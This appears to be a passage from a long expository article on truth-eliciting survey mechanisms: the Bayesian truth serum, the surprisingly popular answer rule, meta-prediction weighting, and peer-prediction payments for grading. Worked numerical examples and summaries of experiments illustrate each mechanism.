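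An operator could use other scores with posterior locality, but would have to ask each respondent for the probability of every possible distribution of answers. With the truth serum, each respondent only has to estimate the percentage of people who will give each answer.

### What the ranking measures

Expertise here is measured by the posterior probability a respondent assigns to the true state on one question. Cvitanić and colleagues distinguish this from a general ability to obtain good signals. The holders of *b* were only lucky in the draw, so their high rank does not predict how they will do next time.

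People who give the same answer receive the same information score, whatever their reasons. Suppose 10% of respondents answer Maine to the Africa question and the geometric mean of the predictions for Maine is 4%. Everyone who answered Maine gets ln(0.10/0.04) = 0.92, including a geographer who measured the distance and a respondent who picked a coastal state at random. If these two also make the same prediction, their total scores are identical.

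In the theory, the geographer and the guesser hold different signals, and there must be as many answer options as signals. The operator could offer "Maine, I'm sure" and "Maine, I'm guessing" as separate options. But he would need to know in advance which distinctions matter, and more options make the predictions harder.

The "true state" in the theorem is the distribution of opinions in the whole population. In the A/B example, knowing this distribution is enough to know the answer, because a 30% share for *b* occurs only if B is true. That isn't so in an example from Cvitanić and colleagues, a survey asking economists whether inflation will exceed a certain level. The economist who best predicts what share of her colleagues expect high inflation isn't necessarily the best at predicting inflation. For elections and market research, the operator wants to know the distribution of opinions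 itself, so the ranking measures the right thing.

### Small groups

The ranking theorem assumes a crowd so large that the share of people giving each answer reveals the state. In a group of ten people in state B, there is a 12% chance that exactly one holds *b*, which makes the answers look like those of a typical crowd in state A. The one person who holds *b* then scores −0.73 and the others score +0.08, even though she assigns the highest probability to the true state. If two people hold *b*, everybody scores zero. With 100 respondents, the chance of a reversed ranking falls to about 1%.

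In *Game of Duels* (2018), Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues state that no algorithm can rank a finite group by posteriors. They instead derive the truth serum's score from pairwise contests. In each duel, a respondent gives her opponent ln(xₖ/yₖ)/n points, where n is the number of respondents, *k* is the opponent's answer, xₖ is the share of respondents who gave that answer, and yₖ is the share she predicted. She gives him points if she underestimated how common his answer was and takes points from him if she overestimated it.

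In the large crowd of the A/B example, a holder of *a* underestimated *b* and pays ln(0.3/0.1875) = 0.47 to each holder of *b*, before the division. A holder of *b* overestimated *a*, so her payment to each holder of *a* is ln(0.7/0.75) = −0.07, which means she receives 0.07. She therefore gains 0.54 from each pair of duels with a holder of *a*. Holders of *a* make up 70% of the crowd, and duels between people with the same answer and prediction cancel out, so her final score is 0.7 × 0.54 = 0.38. The duels can rank any number of people, but in a small group they reward whoever chose the underestimated answer, which is only a proxy for having the best posterior.

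Small groups weaken the incentive for honesty too. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three people who each receive a "high" or "low" signal. There are two possible states. The first has a prior probability of 0.7, and the probability of a high signal is 0.8 in that state and 0.1 in the other. A respondent predicts a 0.764 chance that another person's signal is high if her own is high, and a 0.339 chance if her own is low. With a high signal, she expects a score of −0.45 if she reports "high" and +0.30 if she reports "low".

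This happens because the small-group formula leaves out the respondent and one other person at a time, so only one answer remains to estimate the actual shares. The formula also adds one to the count of each answer to avoid shares of zero, so the estimated share of "high" can only be 2/3 or 1/3. The corresponding predictions are 0.764 and 0.339, so "high" looks less common than predicted in both cases.

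Their robust version makes honesty the best choice for any group of three or more, provided the others are honest and the question has only two possible answers. For each respondent, the operator selects two other people, a reference and a peer, and proceeds as follows:

1. Take the reference's prediction *y* for the share of "high" answers, and let δ be the smaller of *y* and 1 − *y*.
2. Raise the prediction to *y* + δ if the respondent answered "high", or lower it to *y* − δ if she answered "low".
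3. Treat the result as a forecast of the peer's answer. A forecast *q* earns 2q − q² if the peer answered "high" and 1 − q² if he answered "low".
4. Score the respondent's own prediction against the peer's answer by the same rule, and add the two scores.

Under this rule, a forecast scores higher on average the closer it is to what the respondent believes. Suppose her signal is high and the reference predicts 0.339. Her answer changes this forecast to 0.678 if she is honest and to 0 if she lies. She can infer from the 0.339 that the reference's signal was low. Combining that with her own high signal gives her a belief of 0.664, which is much closer to 0.678 than to 0. Over both possible references, she expects the adjusted forecast to score 0.79 if she answers honestly and 0.66 if she lies.

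The robust scores always lie between 0 and 2, so no respondent has to pay the operator. Under the original formula, a respondent who predicts 0% for an answer that somebody gives receives a score of minus infinity.

Witkowski and Parkes prove their result about honesty but make no claim about ranking. For two states, the argument with D_A and D_B also applies to their mechanism, at least on average in a large crowd. In the A/B example, with references and peers drawn at random, holders of *b* score 1.56 on average and holders of *a* score 1.48, which is the correct order. But individual scores depend heavily on the draw. A holder of *a* gets 1.96 if his peer answered *a* and 0.34 if the peer answered *b*, so the operator would have to average over many pairings before ranking anyone.

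A third state can reverse even the averages. Suppose states A, B and C have prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the probability of *b* in each is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 respectively. If B is true, holders of *b* are slightly better informed, because they give B a posterior probability of 0.214 while holders of *a* give it 0.194. The original serum ranks holders of *b* higher in a large crowd, but the robust version gives them an average score of 1.37 and holders of *a* 1.49. Because holders of *b* also consider state C likely, they predict that 54% will answer *b* when only 30% do. The robust version penalises this error heavily because it lacks posterior locality. An operator who chooses the robust version for a small group therefore gets honest answers but gives up the general ranking guarantee.

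### Other equilibria and collusion

The original serum has dishonest equilibria as well as the honest one. If everyone who holds *a* answers *b* and everyone who holds *b* answers *a*, and they all adjust their predictions to match, every score stays the same. The ranking is therefore unchanged, but the operator reads each answer as its opposite. Cvitanić and colleagues show that the equilibria in which any deviation lowers a respondent's expected score are either honest or a relabelling of this kind. They consider the honest one the natural choice for respondents.

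People can also coordinate on uninformative answers. If everyone answers *a* and predicts 100% for it, everyone scores zero. Honest respondents also average zero, so unlike in the peer prediction example, they wouldn't score higher by coordinating this way, but they would save the effort of looking at the evidence. When the others are honest, a respondent in the A/B example who ignores the evidence does best to answer *a* and predict 20% for *b*, for an expected score of −0.04. That small loss is the incentive to look at the evidence, and it disappears if everyone else ignores the evidence too.

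Witkowski and Parkes fix the total payout for groups of four or more. They exclude one randomly chosen person from the scoring and give that person whatever part of the total the others don't earn. No equilibrium can then pay the group more than the honest one does, although uninformative equilibria still exist.

A coalition inside an otherwise honest crowd is more dangerous, because it can make an answer surprisingly common on its own. Suppose a tenth of the respondents in the A/B example secretly agree to answer *b*, whichever answer they hold. The share of *b* rises to 37% in state B and 19% in state A, while the other respondents' predictions stay the same. A member who holds *a* now expects an information score of 0.25 from answering *b*, compared with 0.01 from an honest answer without the coalition. The operator also counts him among the experts. A large crowd gives some protection,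 since ten friends who do the same among ten thousand respondents hardly change the shares.

### Respondents with different priors

The incentive for honesty depends on each person expecting the crowd to underestimate how common her true answer is. This follows from Bayes' rule when respondents share a common prior, but it can fail when they don't. For example, a vegetarian may believe that most people greatly overestimate the number of vegetarians, so she expects "vegetarian" to be less common than predicted. She can then raise her expected score by denying that she is one.

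Witkowski and Parkes also developed a mechanism for two-answer questions that works without a common prior. It requires the operator to question each person before and after she receives her signal. A rating site can question a hotel guest before and after her stay, but a pollster usually reaches people only after they have formed their opinions.

### Experiments on honesty

Few survey respondents would work through these formulas. According to *Game of Duels*, the operator in practice tells people that he will reward them using the truth serum and that honesty maximises their score, but doesn't explain the rule. Whether this works is an empirical question.

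Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the truth serum by asking people which items on a list they recognised. The lists included invented items, called foils, so any claim to recognise one was an error or a lie. People whose pay depended on their truth-serum scores claimed to recognise fewer foils than control groups did, even when the experimenters also gave them an incentive to exaggerate.

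The score can discourage such claims. If people predict that 10% will claim to know a foil and only 2% do, a respondent who claims to know it scores ln(0.02/0.10) = −1.61, while one who admits ignorance scores ln(0.98/0.90) = 0.09.

Some participants received payments based on their scores without any explanation, and they claimed fewer foils as the survey went on. Weaver and Prelec take this as a sign that these participants learned from the payments, whereas a reduction among people who had been told to be honest might only show that they trusted the experimenter. The serum also did better than a solemn oath to tell the truth. In another test, on contributing to a public good, it eliminated the bias common in surveys that ask people what they would pay.

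*Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices with Incentives for Truth-telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012) surveyed over 2,000 psychologists anonymously about their own conduct. Incentives for truth-telling increased admissions, especially of practices that respondents considered harder to defend. Unlike answers about the foils, these answers can't be checked, so interpreting the increase as greater honesty assumes that psychologists are more likely to hide questionable practices than to invent them.

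The usual alternative is to discard respondents who fail attention checks, but Neville and Williams (2025) point out in *Does Truth Pay?* that this may leave an unrepresentative sample. The serum's complexity is a drawback, though, and Lehmann's review suggests that simpler, more intuitive mechanisms may be easier to test and apply.

### Do high scorers know more?

Fewer false claims in a recognition test show that the payments reduce exaggeration, but not that the people with the highest scores know the most. That second claim depends on the further assumptions behind the ranking theorem. To test it, researchers have to compare the scores with an independent measure of knowledge.

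Miller, Bailey and Kirlik (2014), in *Exploring the Utility of Bayesian Truth Serum for Assessing Design Knowledge*, used the serum to assess how much students learned in design courses. MIT's Sloan Neuroeconomics Lab has also applied it to chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts. These are useful test cases because the serum's rankings can be checked, for example against chess players' ratings or the eventual outcomes of forecasts. A convincing test would also need questions that most people get wrong, since on easy questions ranking people by how often they agree with the majority would favour the same people as the serum.

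## Surprisingly popular answers and predictions about other people

Geography has plenty of questions that most people get wrong. Many believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because it is a large and historic city there, and only a minority know that the capital is Harrisburg. Prelec and colleagues proposed a rule that can find the minority's answer in such cases, using the truth serum's two questions:

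1. Ask each respondent for an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who will choose each answer.
2. Average everybody's predictions.
3. Choose the answer whose actual share is higher than its average predicted share.

An answer is surprisingly popular when more people give it than respondents predicted. People who thought Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania expected almost everyone to agree with them, while those who correctly answered "no" expected to be in the minority. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore very high, and the actual share was lower, which made "no" surprisingly popular. Seattle is not the capital of Washington, but 68% answered "yes", and the average prediction was 89%. The rule can also favour the majority. Most people correctly believe that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, and "yes" was more common than predicted.

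In the A/B example, the 70% who hold *a* predict that 18.75% of people will answer *b*, and the 30% who hold *b* predict 25%, so the average prediction is 20.6%. The actual share is 30%, so *b* is surprisingly popular and the rule correctly selects B. If the true state were A, only 10% would answer *b*, below the average prediction of 19.4%, and the rule would correctly select A.

### Why people underestimate the correct answer

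The respondents in the example know that *b* has a share of 10% in state A and 30% in state B, but they don't know which state they are in, so each predicts a share between 10% and 30%. The actual share is at one end of this range, so the average prediction is too low if B is true and too high if A is true.

Prelec and colleagues prove that people always underestimate the share of the correct answer when there are two possible answers, the crowd is very large, respondents reason correctly from a common prior, and not everyone votes for the correct answer. The proof first shows that votes for B are more common when B is true. By Bayes' rule,

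(share voting B if B is true) / (share voting B if A is true) = (odds of B given a vote for B) / (prior odds of B)

In the example, a vote for B implies odds of 0.75/0.25 = 3 and the prior odds are 1, so the ratio is 3, which matches the ratio of 30% to 10%. The ratio is always above 1, because people who vote for B think it more probable than the others do, and the prior lies between the two groups. The second step is the argument about the range. Each prediction is an average of the two possible shares, weighted by the respondent's probabilities for the two states, so anyone who isn't certain of the true answer underestimates its share.

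The rule needs some disagreement among respondents. Suppose the prior probability of B is 0.2. Even holders of *b* then give B a probability of only 0.43, so everyone votes for A and predicts that everyone else will too, whichever state is true. The operator can instead ask whether the probability of B is above 0.3. Holders of *b* say yes, and holders of *a*, who put it at 0.16, say no. Holders of *b* predict that 19% will say yes, and holders of *a* predict 13%. If B is true, the actual share is again 30%, more than either group predicted. The theorem covers thresholds of this kind.

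Respondents don't have to do the whole calculation. Suppose each one considers only the state she finds more likely. Holders of *a* then predict 10% for *b*, and holders of *b* predict 30%. The average is 16% if B is true and 12% if A is true, so the rule still selects the right answer in both cases. Respondents who find the task too hard and write 50% pull the average towards 50%, which makes the rule more like a majority vote. Lying is a more serious problem, since a respondent can help her favourite answer win by predicting a low share for it. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the truth serum to set respondents' pay, to discourage this.

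### What votes and confidence leave out

Majority voting fails in the A/B example because most people hold *a* in both states. The evidence for B is that *b* is three times as common as it would be in state A, but a vote count doesn't show how common *b* would be in state A.

Confidence doesn't provide that information either. An operator who knows each person's confidence could add up the confidence of each answer's supporters, average all respondents' probabilities for B, or choose the answer whose supporters are more confident on average. The table applies these three rules to the two crowds from earlier, which have identical votes and confidences but different correct answers.

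| Rule | Minority right (B is true) | Majority right (A is true) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A | A |
| Total confidence (0.39 for A, 0.23 for B) | A | A |
| Average probability of B (0.53) | B | B |
| Most confident supporters (0.56 for A, 0.75 for B) | B | B |
| Surprisingly popular answer | B | A |

Only the last rule gives the right answer for both crowds, because it compares the 30% who answer *b* with the average prediction of that share, which is 21% in the first crowd and 47% in the second.

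### More than two answers

With three or more answers, people still underestimate how many others will choose the correct one, but they may also underestimate how many will choose a wrong one. Suppose states A, B and C are equally likely, and the true state is A. In state A, 20% of people vote for A, 70% for B and 10% for C. In state B, the shares are 10%, 80% and 10%, and in state C they are 10%, 10% and 80%.

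| Answer | Actual share | Average prediction | Prediction-normalised vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 14.2% | 1.50 |
| B | 70% | 63.7% | 1.31 |
| C | 10% | 22.2% | 0.30 |

Both A and B are surprisingly popular, and B exceeds its prediction by slightly more percentage points. Prelec and colleagues therefore use a different quantity, the prediction-normalised vote in the last column:

V(k) = xₖ × Σ P(i|k) / P(k|i), summed over all answers *i*

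Here xₖ is the share of people who answered *k*, and P(i|k) is their average prediction for the share who answered *i*. People who answered A predict shares of 15% for A, 57.5% for B and 27.5% for C. The predicted share for A is 14.4% among people who answered B and 11% among those who answered C. So V(A) = 0.2 × (1 + 0.575/0.144 + 0.275/0.11) = 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5.

The sum equals one divided by the prior probability of signal *k*, so V(k) is the ratio whose logarithm determines the truth serum's ranking. The three groups give the true state probabilities of 0.50, 0.44 and 0.10, and the values 1.50, 1.31 and 0.30 are three times these probabilities. The method therefore selects the best-informed group's answer.

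The best-informed group can vote for the wrong answer. Suppose supporters of the correct answer give it a probability of 0.40, while another group gives it 0.45 but votes for a rival answer that it gives 0.55. The second group is better informed because it gives the correct answer a higher probability, but the method selects the rival. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that each answer's supporters give it a higher probability than anyone else does.

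Sometimes the correct answer gets no votes. Prelec and colleagues imagine three equally likely coins, of which one lands heads two times out of three, one lands tails two times out of three, and one is fair. Each person sees one toss of the actual coin. Those who see heads vote for the first coin and those who see tails vote for the second, so nobody votes for the fair coin even when it is the actual one. The operator can still identify the actual coin if people report their tosses, their probabilities for all three coins and their predictions of other people's tosses. The operator uses the probabilities and predictions to calculate how often each coin should land heads, then chooses the coin whose rate of heads matches the reported tosses.

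### The original experiments

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on questions with known answers in four subjects.

| Subject | Respondents | Questions for each group |
|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 51 MIT business students, 32 Princeton students and 33 members of the MIT community | 50 statements |
| General knowledge | 39 online workers | 80 statements |
| Skin lesions, benign or malignant | 25 dermatologists, each of whom saw 60 of the images | 80 images |
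| Art prices, above or below $30,000 | 20 art professionals and 20 MIT graduate students | 90 works |

If the three groups for state capitals and the two for art count separately, there are 490 items. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors on them than majority voting. On items where respondents also stated their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than confidence-weighted voting. It also made 22.2% fewer than choosing the side with the higher average confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant. (The paper gives the number of items with confidence ratings as 290, although the three studies that collected them add up to 210.)

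The improvement varied by subject. It was 48% for state capitals, where every statement named the state's largest city and so gave many people the same misleading clue. It was only 14% for general knowledge, even though the researchers had chosen the statements so that majorities in pilot studies got about half of them wrong. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the general knowledge statements, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies. Because these predictions were so close to 50%, the rule rarely chose a different answer from the majority.

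The art prices show how sensible guesses can make a majority wrong. Expensive works are rare, so someone who doesn't recognise a painting does well to guess a low price. A vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. For a work priced at $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, while the majority of the panel had only a 10% chance. The respondents expected few votes for the higher category, so about 25% of the votes was enough to make it surprisingly popular.

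The results don't show how much the rule would help on ordinary questions, because these sets contain so many that mislead people. Prelec and colleagues also ran simulations with randomly chosen prior and signal probabilities. Individuals were right 75% of the time and majorities 86%, and in large groups the surprisingly popular answer was almost always right. But only about 40% of simulated studies with 30 respondents and 50 questions showed a statistically significant advantage over majority voting, so a single small study that shows no advantage is weak evidence against the rule.

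### Prediction errors as a measure of expertise

The predictions can also help identify the better-informed respondents. When B is true in the A/B example, holders of *b* underestimate the share of *b* by 5 percentage points and holders of *a* by 11.25. Each error equals the probability the person gives to the false state times the 20-point difference in that share between the two states (0.25 × 20 and 0.5625 × 20). So with two states, ideal respondents who predict the votes best also give the highest probability to the truth. The operator can measure their prediction errors once he has counted the votes.

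Real predictions depend on other skills too. An experienced pollster might predict the votes accurately without knowing which city is the capital. Zhang, Jahani and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*, looked for a link between accurate predictions and correct answers in 89 people's responses to the 50 state-capital statements, collected by Wilkening, Martinie and Howe for *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (2022). Respondents gave a probability that each statement was true and predicted the average probability that others would give. When a person predicted the average well, she was also more likely to be right about the capital. The analysis compares each person's responses with her own responses to other statements, so it doesn't establish that good predictors know more in general.

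Zhang and colleagues turn this relationship into a rule for choosing answers. The operator divides respondents into those who think the statement is true and those who think it is false, averages each side's predictions, and chooses the side that came closer to the actual average. In their illustration, two people who reject a statement predict an average probability of 55%, and four who accept it predict 75%. The actual average is 60%, so the rule selects "false". The rule made 2 errors on the 50 statements, while the other methods made between 3 and 24. On a set of 500 science statements, it did better than majority voting and about as well as more complex methods that use meta-predictions.

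A rule this simple is also easier to explain to the people who rely on its answers. In an experiment with about 800 people, Zhang and colleagues told some participants which side had better predicted other people's estimates. Learning this improved their own estimates more than learning what the majority thought or which side was more confident.

### Estimating a person's expertise across questions

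McCoy and Prelec describe a way to estimate lasting differences in knowledge in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*. Their model assumes that people arrive at their answers and predictions as follows:

1. Each question has its own prior and signal probabilities, which the respondents know and the operator doesn't. Signal *b* must be more likely in state B than in state A, but it may be the rarer signal in both.
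2. A respondent receives a signal, calculates her posterior and usually votes for the more likely answer.
3. She predicts other people's votes by the same reasoning, with some random error.

A computer program then calculates which values of the unknown quantities, including the correct answers, are most probable given the votes and predictions.

Each respondent also has a level of "information expertise" *I* between 0 and 1. If *p* is the basic probability of receiving the correct signal on a question, her own probability is

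p + I(1 − p)

In state B of the A/B example, *p* is 0.3. A respondent with *I* = 0.5 would receive signal *b* with probability 0.65, and one with *I* = 1 would always receive it. The measure is relative to the question's difficulty, so someone with no expertise still does well on easy questions.

McCoy and Prelec don't allow negative expertise in their model. If they did, the model could classify a few people who are right on every question as people who reliably receive the wrong signal, and select the mistaken majority's answers. Cultural consensus theory needs a similar assumption to rule out negative competences.

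When applied to one question at a time, the model made 27% fewer errors than majority voting on the 490 items. Its answers did not differ significantly from the surprisingly popular ones, but it also gives a probability for each answer. Without the predictions, the model's conclusions almost exactly followed the vote shares. For the state capitals, the prior it inferred for each city correlated at about 0.5 with the number of web pages mentioning the city and state together, which suggests that the prior captures something like common knowledge.

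Estimated expertise correlated at 0.79 with the accuracy of the 220 respondents. A modern version of cultural consensus theory reached 0.74 using the answers alone, so on average the predictions improved the ranking of people only slightly. The difference was larger, 0.85 against 0.74, after adjusting for how often each person sided with the majority and how often they answered "true".

Cultural consensus theory also benefited from the wording of the questions. It estimates each respondent's tendency to answer "true", which is informative when every statement names the largest city in a state. McCoy and Prelec reversed half the questions in each dataset, as if the statements had said that the city was *not* the capital. In four datasets, cultural consensus theory then did no better than chance, while their own model's accuracy hardly changed. Their later *A Bayesian Hierarchical Model of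 Crowd Wisdom* also works with single questions and estimates expertise when there are several.

### Forecasters with no track record

Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, look for expertise within a single question. Each forecaster gives a probability *P* and predicts the average probability *M* that others will give. The operator then takes a weighted average of the forecasts, in which each person's weight is proportional to

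|P − M|

In the model, a forecaster's weight is proportional to how far her private information moved her forecast from the common prior. A forecaster with no private information has no reason to expect others to differ from her on average, so her weight is zero.

In the A/B example, holders of *b* give B a probability of 0.75 and expect an average of 0.516, a gap of 0.234. Holders of *a* give it 0.4375 and expect 0.496, a gap of 0.059. Each holder of *b* therefore gets four times the weight of a holder of *a*, which raises the group's forecast for B from 0.53 to 0.63. Martinie and colleagues then move the forecast further from 0.5, because group averages tend to be too cautious. Their formula is

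p^2.5 / (p^2.5 + (1 − p)^2.5)

and it turns 0.63 into 0.80.

The weights measure how far a signal moved someone, whether towards the truth or away from it. If A were true, the 10% who hold *b* would still get four times the weight. The weighted forecast for B would then be 0.53 before the adjustment, on the wrong side of one half, while a simple average would give 0.47. Martinie and colleagues therefore expect an improvement over many questions but don't guarantee one on each. They argue that people with better sources of information will get more weight on average.

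They tested the method on 500 true-or-false science statements from American school material, at five levels of difficulty. The 459 online participants whose data they kept each judged 100 statements. On a scale where a perfect set of forecasts scores 100, the method scored 6.6 points higher than a simple average and 6.2 points higher than an average with the same adjustment for caution. It also beat minimal pivoting, which corrects the average by adding the gap between each person's forecast and her prediction, by 3.4 points when both had the adjustment.

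On the hardest statements, the method was about 9 points better than the adjusted average, but on the easiest, where most people knew the answer, the two did not differ significantly. This is what one would expect if the method gives more weight to experts, although the scores measure only the accuracy of the group's forecast, not that of the individuals who received the most weight. The method had no significant advantage on an existing set of college basketball forecasts. Martinie and colleagues suggest that this crowd contained no experts.

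### Football games and elections

Sports results are a harder test, because nobody can know the answer in advance. The first test of the surprisingly popular rule on future events covered the 256 games of the 2017–18 season in the NFL, the American professional football league. A hundred online workers made predictions each week, and the main analysis used only those who rated themselves "extremely knowledgeable". *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games”*, by Lee, Danileiko and Vi, reports that the rule picked 170 winners, correcting the figure of 174 in their 2018 paper. That was better than 69 of 94 media experts, but slightly worse than a majority vote among the same workers or among the media experts.

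The rule was right and the workers' majority wrong in 41 games, and the reverse happened in 39, counting ties as errors, so overruling the majority was about as likely to hurt as to help. A small difference could decide the rule's choice. In the game between the Cleveland Browns and the Pittsburgh Steelers, the rule chose the Browns because 22% of the group chose them and the average prediction was that 20% would, but the Steelers won. The group averaged 18 people over the season, and 22% of 18 is about four people. If one fewer had chosen the Browns, the rule would probably have chosen the Steelers.

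In the Philadelphia question, the people who vote "no" know a fact that the others don't. A fan who picks the weaker team may have only a hunch, and if so, the gap between the votes and the predictions is unrelated to who will win. Prelec and colleagues claim only that the rule finds the best answer given the available evidence, and the team with the better chance often loses.

In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) compared whole samples with subgroups of experts, using 216 NFL games from the 2018 season and 110 races in that year's American elections. They registered their analysis plans in advance.

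| Sample | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted vote | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFL, all students | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| NFL, students with the best quiz scores | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| Elections, all online workers | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| Elections, self-rated experts | 77.3% | 76.4% | 71.8% |
| Elections, workers with perfect quiz scores | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% |

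Individual students picked the winner of a football game only 52.8% of the time, so the full sample had little knowledge for any rule to use. Among the students and workers who did best on a knowledge quiz, choosing the surprisingly popular answer was the most accurate of the three rules. It beat majority voting by only 2.5 football games and 3.5 election races, but Rutchick and colleagues reach the same conclusion for experts identified by testing across all three of their studies, the third of which covered basketball. Forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight were more accurate than every one of these groups, correctly predicting 62.0% of the football games and 86.4% of the races.

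Selecting experts by quiz requires questions with known answers, which partly defeats the purpose. Self-ratings don't require them, but in the elections they produced the worst result in the table. This may be partly because only 32 workers rated themselves extremely knowledgeable. Each predicted 25 of the 110 races, so the group made an average of about seven predictions per race.

### Experts who misjudge the crowd

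The rule can also fail when a minority knows the answer, if people's predictions are inaccurate enough. People tend to expect others to answer as they do. McCoy and Prelec cite a study in which students willing to walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent" predicted that 61% of other students would do the same, while unwilling students predicted 30%. Some difference of this kind is reasonable, as in the theory behind the truth serum, but experts may take it too far and assume that everyone knows what they know.

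In the A/B example with B true, holders of *b* should predict 25% for their own answer. If they predict 60%, the average prediction rises to 31%, just above the actual share of 30%, and the rule wrongly selects A. Only a fairly large error has this effect, because the average stays below 30% as long as they predict less than 56%.

Smaller mistakes by the majority can also make the wrong answer win. Suppose A is true, so that 10% answer *b*, and holders of *a* predict only 5% for *b* when they should predict 18.75%. The average prediction falls to 7%, below the actual 10%, so *b* becomes surprisingly popular although it is wrong. A majority that overestimates how many people agree with it can make almost any dissenting answer look surprisingly popular, whether or not the dissenters are experts. In the 2017–18 football data, predicted agreement correlated at only about 0.3 with actual agreement,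 so errors of this size are a realistic concern.

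## Peer scores tested in grading and forecasting

Many people predict other people's answers poorly, and their errors can cause methods that rely on these predictions to fail. An operator with many similar questions doesn't need the predictions, because the operator can estimate from the answers how often people would agree by chance. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes these as the two ways around peer prediction's need for prior knowledge. Single-task methods ask respondents for the missing information, while multi-task methods estimate it from answers to many tasks.

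Peer grading is a common application of peer scores, because each student grades several classmates' essays and the teacher can't check them all. Expertise here means how often a grader is right, or how close her grades or forecasts come to the truth.

### Agreement beyond chance

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposed the first multi-task payment, for tasks with two possible answers. A grader earns one point if she agrees with a peer on an essay. The operator then subtracts the rate at which the two would agree by chance, estimated from essays that only one of them graded.

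Suppose Ann passes 60% of her other essays and Bob passes 80% of his. If their grades were unrelated, they would agree 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the time. Ann therefore earns 0.44 if she and Bob agree on an essay and −0.56 if they disagree. If both pass every essay, they always agree, but their expected agreement by chance is also 100%, so they earn nothing. A grader who tosses a coin earns zero on average, whatever the coin's bias.

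In the earlier peer prediction example, buyers who all wrote "good" without trying the product earned more than honest buyers. Here, giving the same grade without doing the work is still an equilibrium, but it pays nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more, even if graders differ in ability. Graders earn the same if they all reverse every grade. But honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium if each task has some chance, however small, of going to a trusted grader who is honest and right more than half the time. The operator doesn't have to know who the trusted graders are.

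Let *p* be the probability that a grader is right, *q* the probability that her peer is right, and *h* the share of essays that deserve to pass. If the graders make mistakes independently, and equally often on good and bad essays, the expected payment per essay is

2h(1 − h)(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

When the peer is right 70% of the time and half the essays are good, a grader who is right 90% of the time earns 0.16 per essay and one who is right 60% of the time earns 0.04. These amounts are half the corrected match rates in the product formula for competence, so on average the payments rank the two graders correctly.

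The payments shrink when one answer is much more common than the other. If 95% of essays deserve to pass, the better grader's expected score falls from 0.16 to 0.03. Ability also affects the incentive to work. If reading an essay takes effort worth one dollar and the operator pays ten dollars per point, the better grader expects $1.60 in the balanced case and reads the essays. The weaker grader expects only $0.40 from reading, so she does better to toss a coin. She would read the essays only if the operator paid more than $25 per point.

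### More than two answers

With three or more possible grades, subtracting chance agreement no longer guarantees honesty. In the example below, each cell shows how often Ann and Bob would give that pair of grades to the same essay if both were honest, with the frequency expected by chance in brackets.

| | Bob: excellent | Bob: good | Bob: fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: excellent | 16% (9%) | 13% (12%) | 1% (9%) |
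| Ann: good | 13% (12%) | 14% (16%) | 13% (12%) |
| Ann: fail | 1% (9%) | 13% (12%) | 16% (9%) |

Ann and Bob choose "good" for the same essay less often than they would by chance. If both are honest, they agree on 46% of essays, against 34% by chance, so Ann earns the difference, 0.12. If she changes every "good" to "excellent", they agree on 45%, against 30% by chance, and she earns 0.15.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) solves this problem with the Correlated Agreement mechanism. It awards a point when two graders give the same essay a pair of grades that occurs more often than chance would predict, even if the grades differ. It subtracts a point when their grades on two unrelated essays form such a pair. In the example, "excellent" with "good" and "good" with "fail" now count, while "good" with "good" does not. Ann earns 0.84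 − 0.66 = 0.18 by grading honestly and 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15 by upgrading her "good" essays.

Under this mechanism, no equilibrium pays more than honesty, and strategies that skip looking at the essays pay strictly less. Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021) point out in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* that the operator only needs to know which pairs of answers are positively correlated and which negatively, not their exact frequencies. With many tasks, the operator can learn this from the reports, but then the guarantee is only approximate.

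### Paying by determinant

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a payment that needs no such learning. For pass/fail grades, the operator divides the essays into two batches and counts the four possible combinations of grades in each. He then calculates the determinant of each table of counts:

(both pass × both fail) − (only Ann passes × only Bob passes)

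The payment is the product of the two batches' determinants. Suppose that in the first batch of five essays, Ann and Bob both pass two, both fail two, and only Ann passes the last. The determinant is 2 × 2 − 1 × 0 = 4. In the second batch, they both pass three, both fail one, and only Bob passes the last, so the determinant is 3 × 1 − 0 × 1 = 3. Ann's payment is therefore 4 × 3 = 12.

If she had passed every essay, each determinant would be zero. If she had reversed every grade, both determinants would change sign and she would still earn 12. The operator therefore doesn't need to know whether Ann and Bob tend to agree or to disagree.

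Because the batches are independent, the expected payment is proportional to the square of the determinant of the true joint frequencies. Kong uses this determinant as a form of mutual information. Misreporting multiplies the determinant by a factor between −1 and 1. If Ann turns a third of her fails into passes, the factor is 2/3, and her expected payment falls to 4/9 of what she would get by reporting honestly. The factor doesn't depend on Bob's strategy, so honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning a best choice whatever others do. The mechanism needs only twice as many tasks as there are possible answers, which is four for pass/fail grades.

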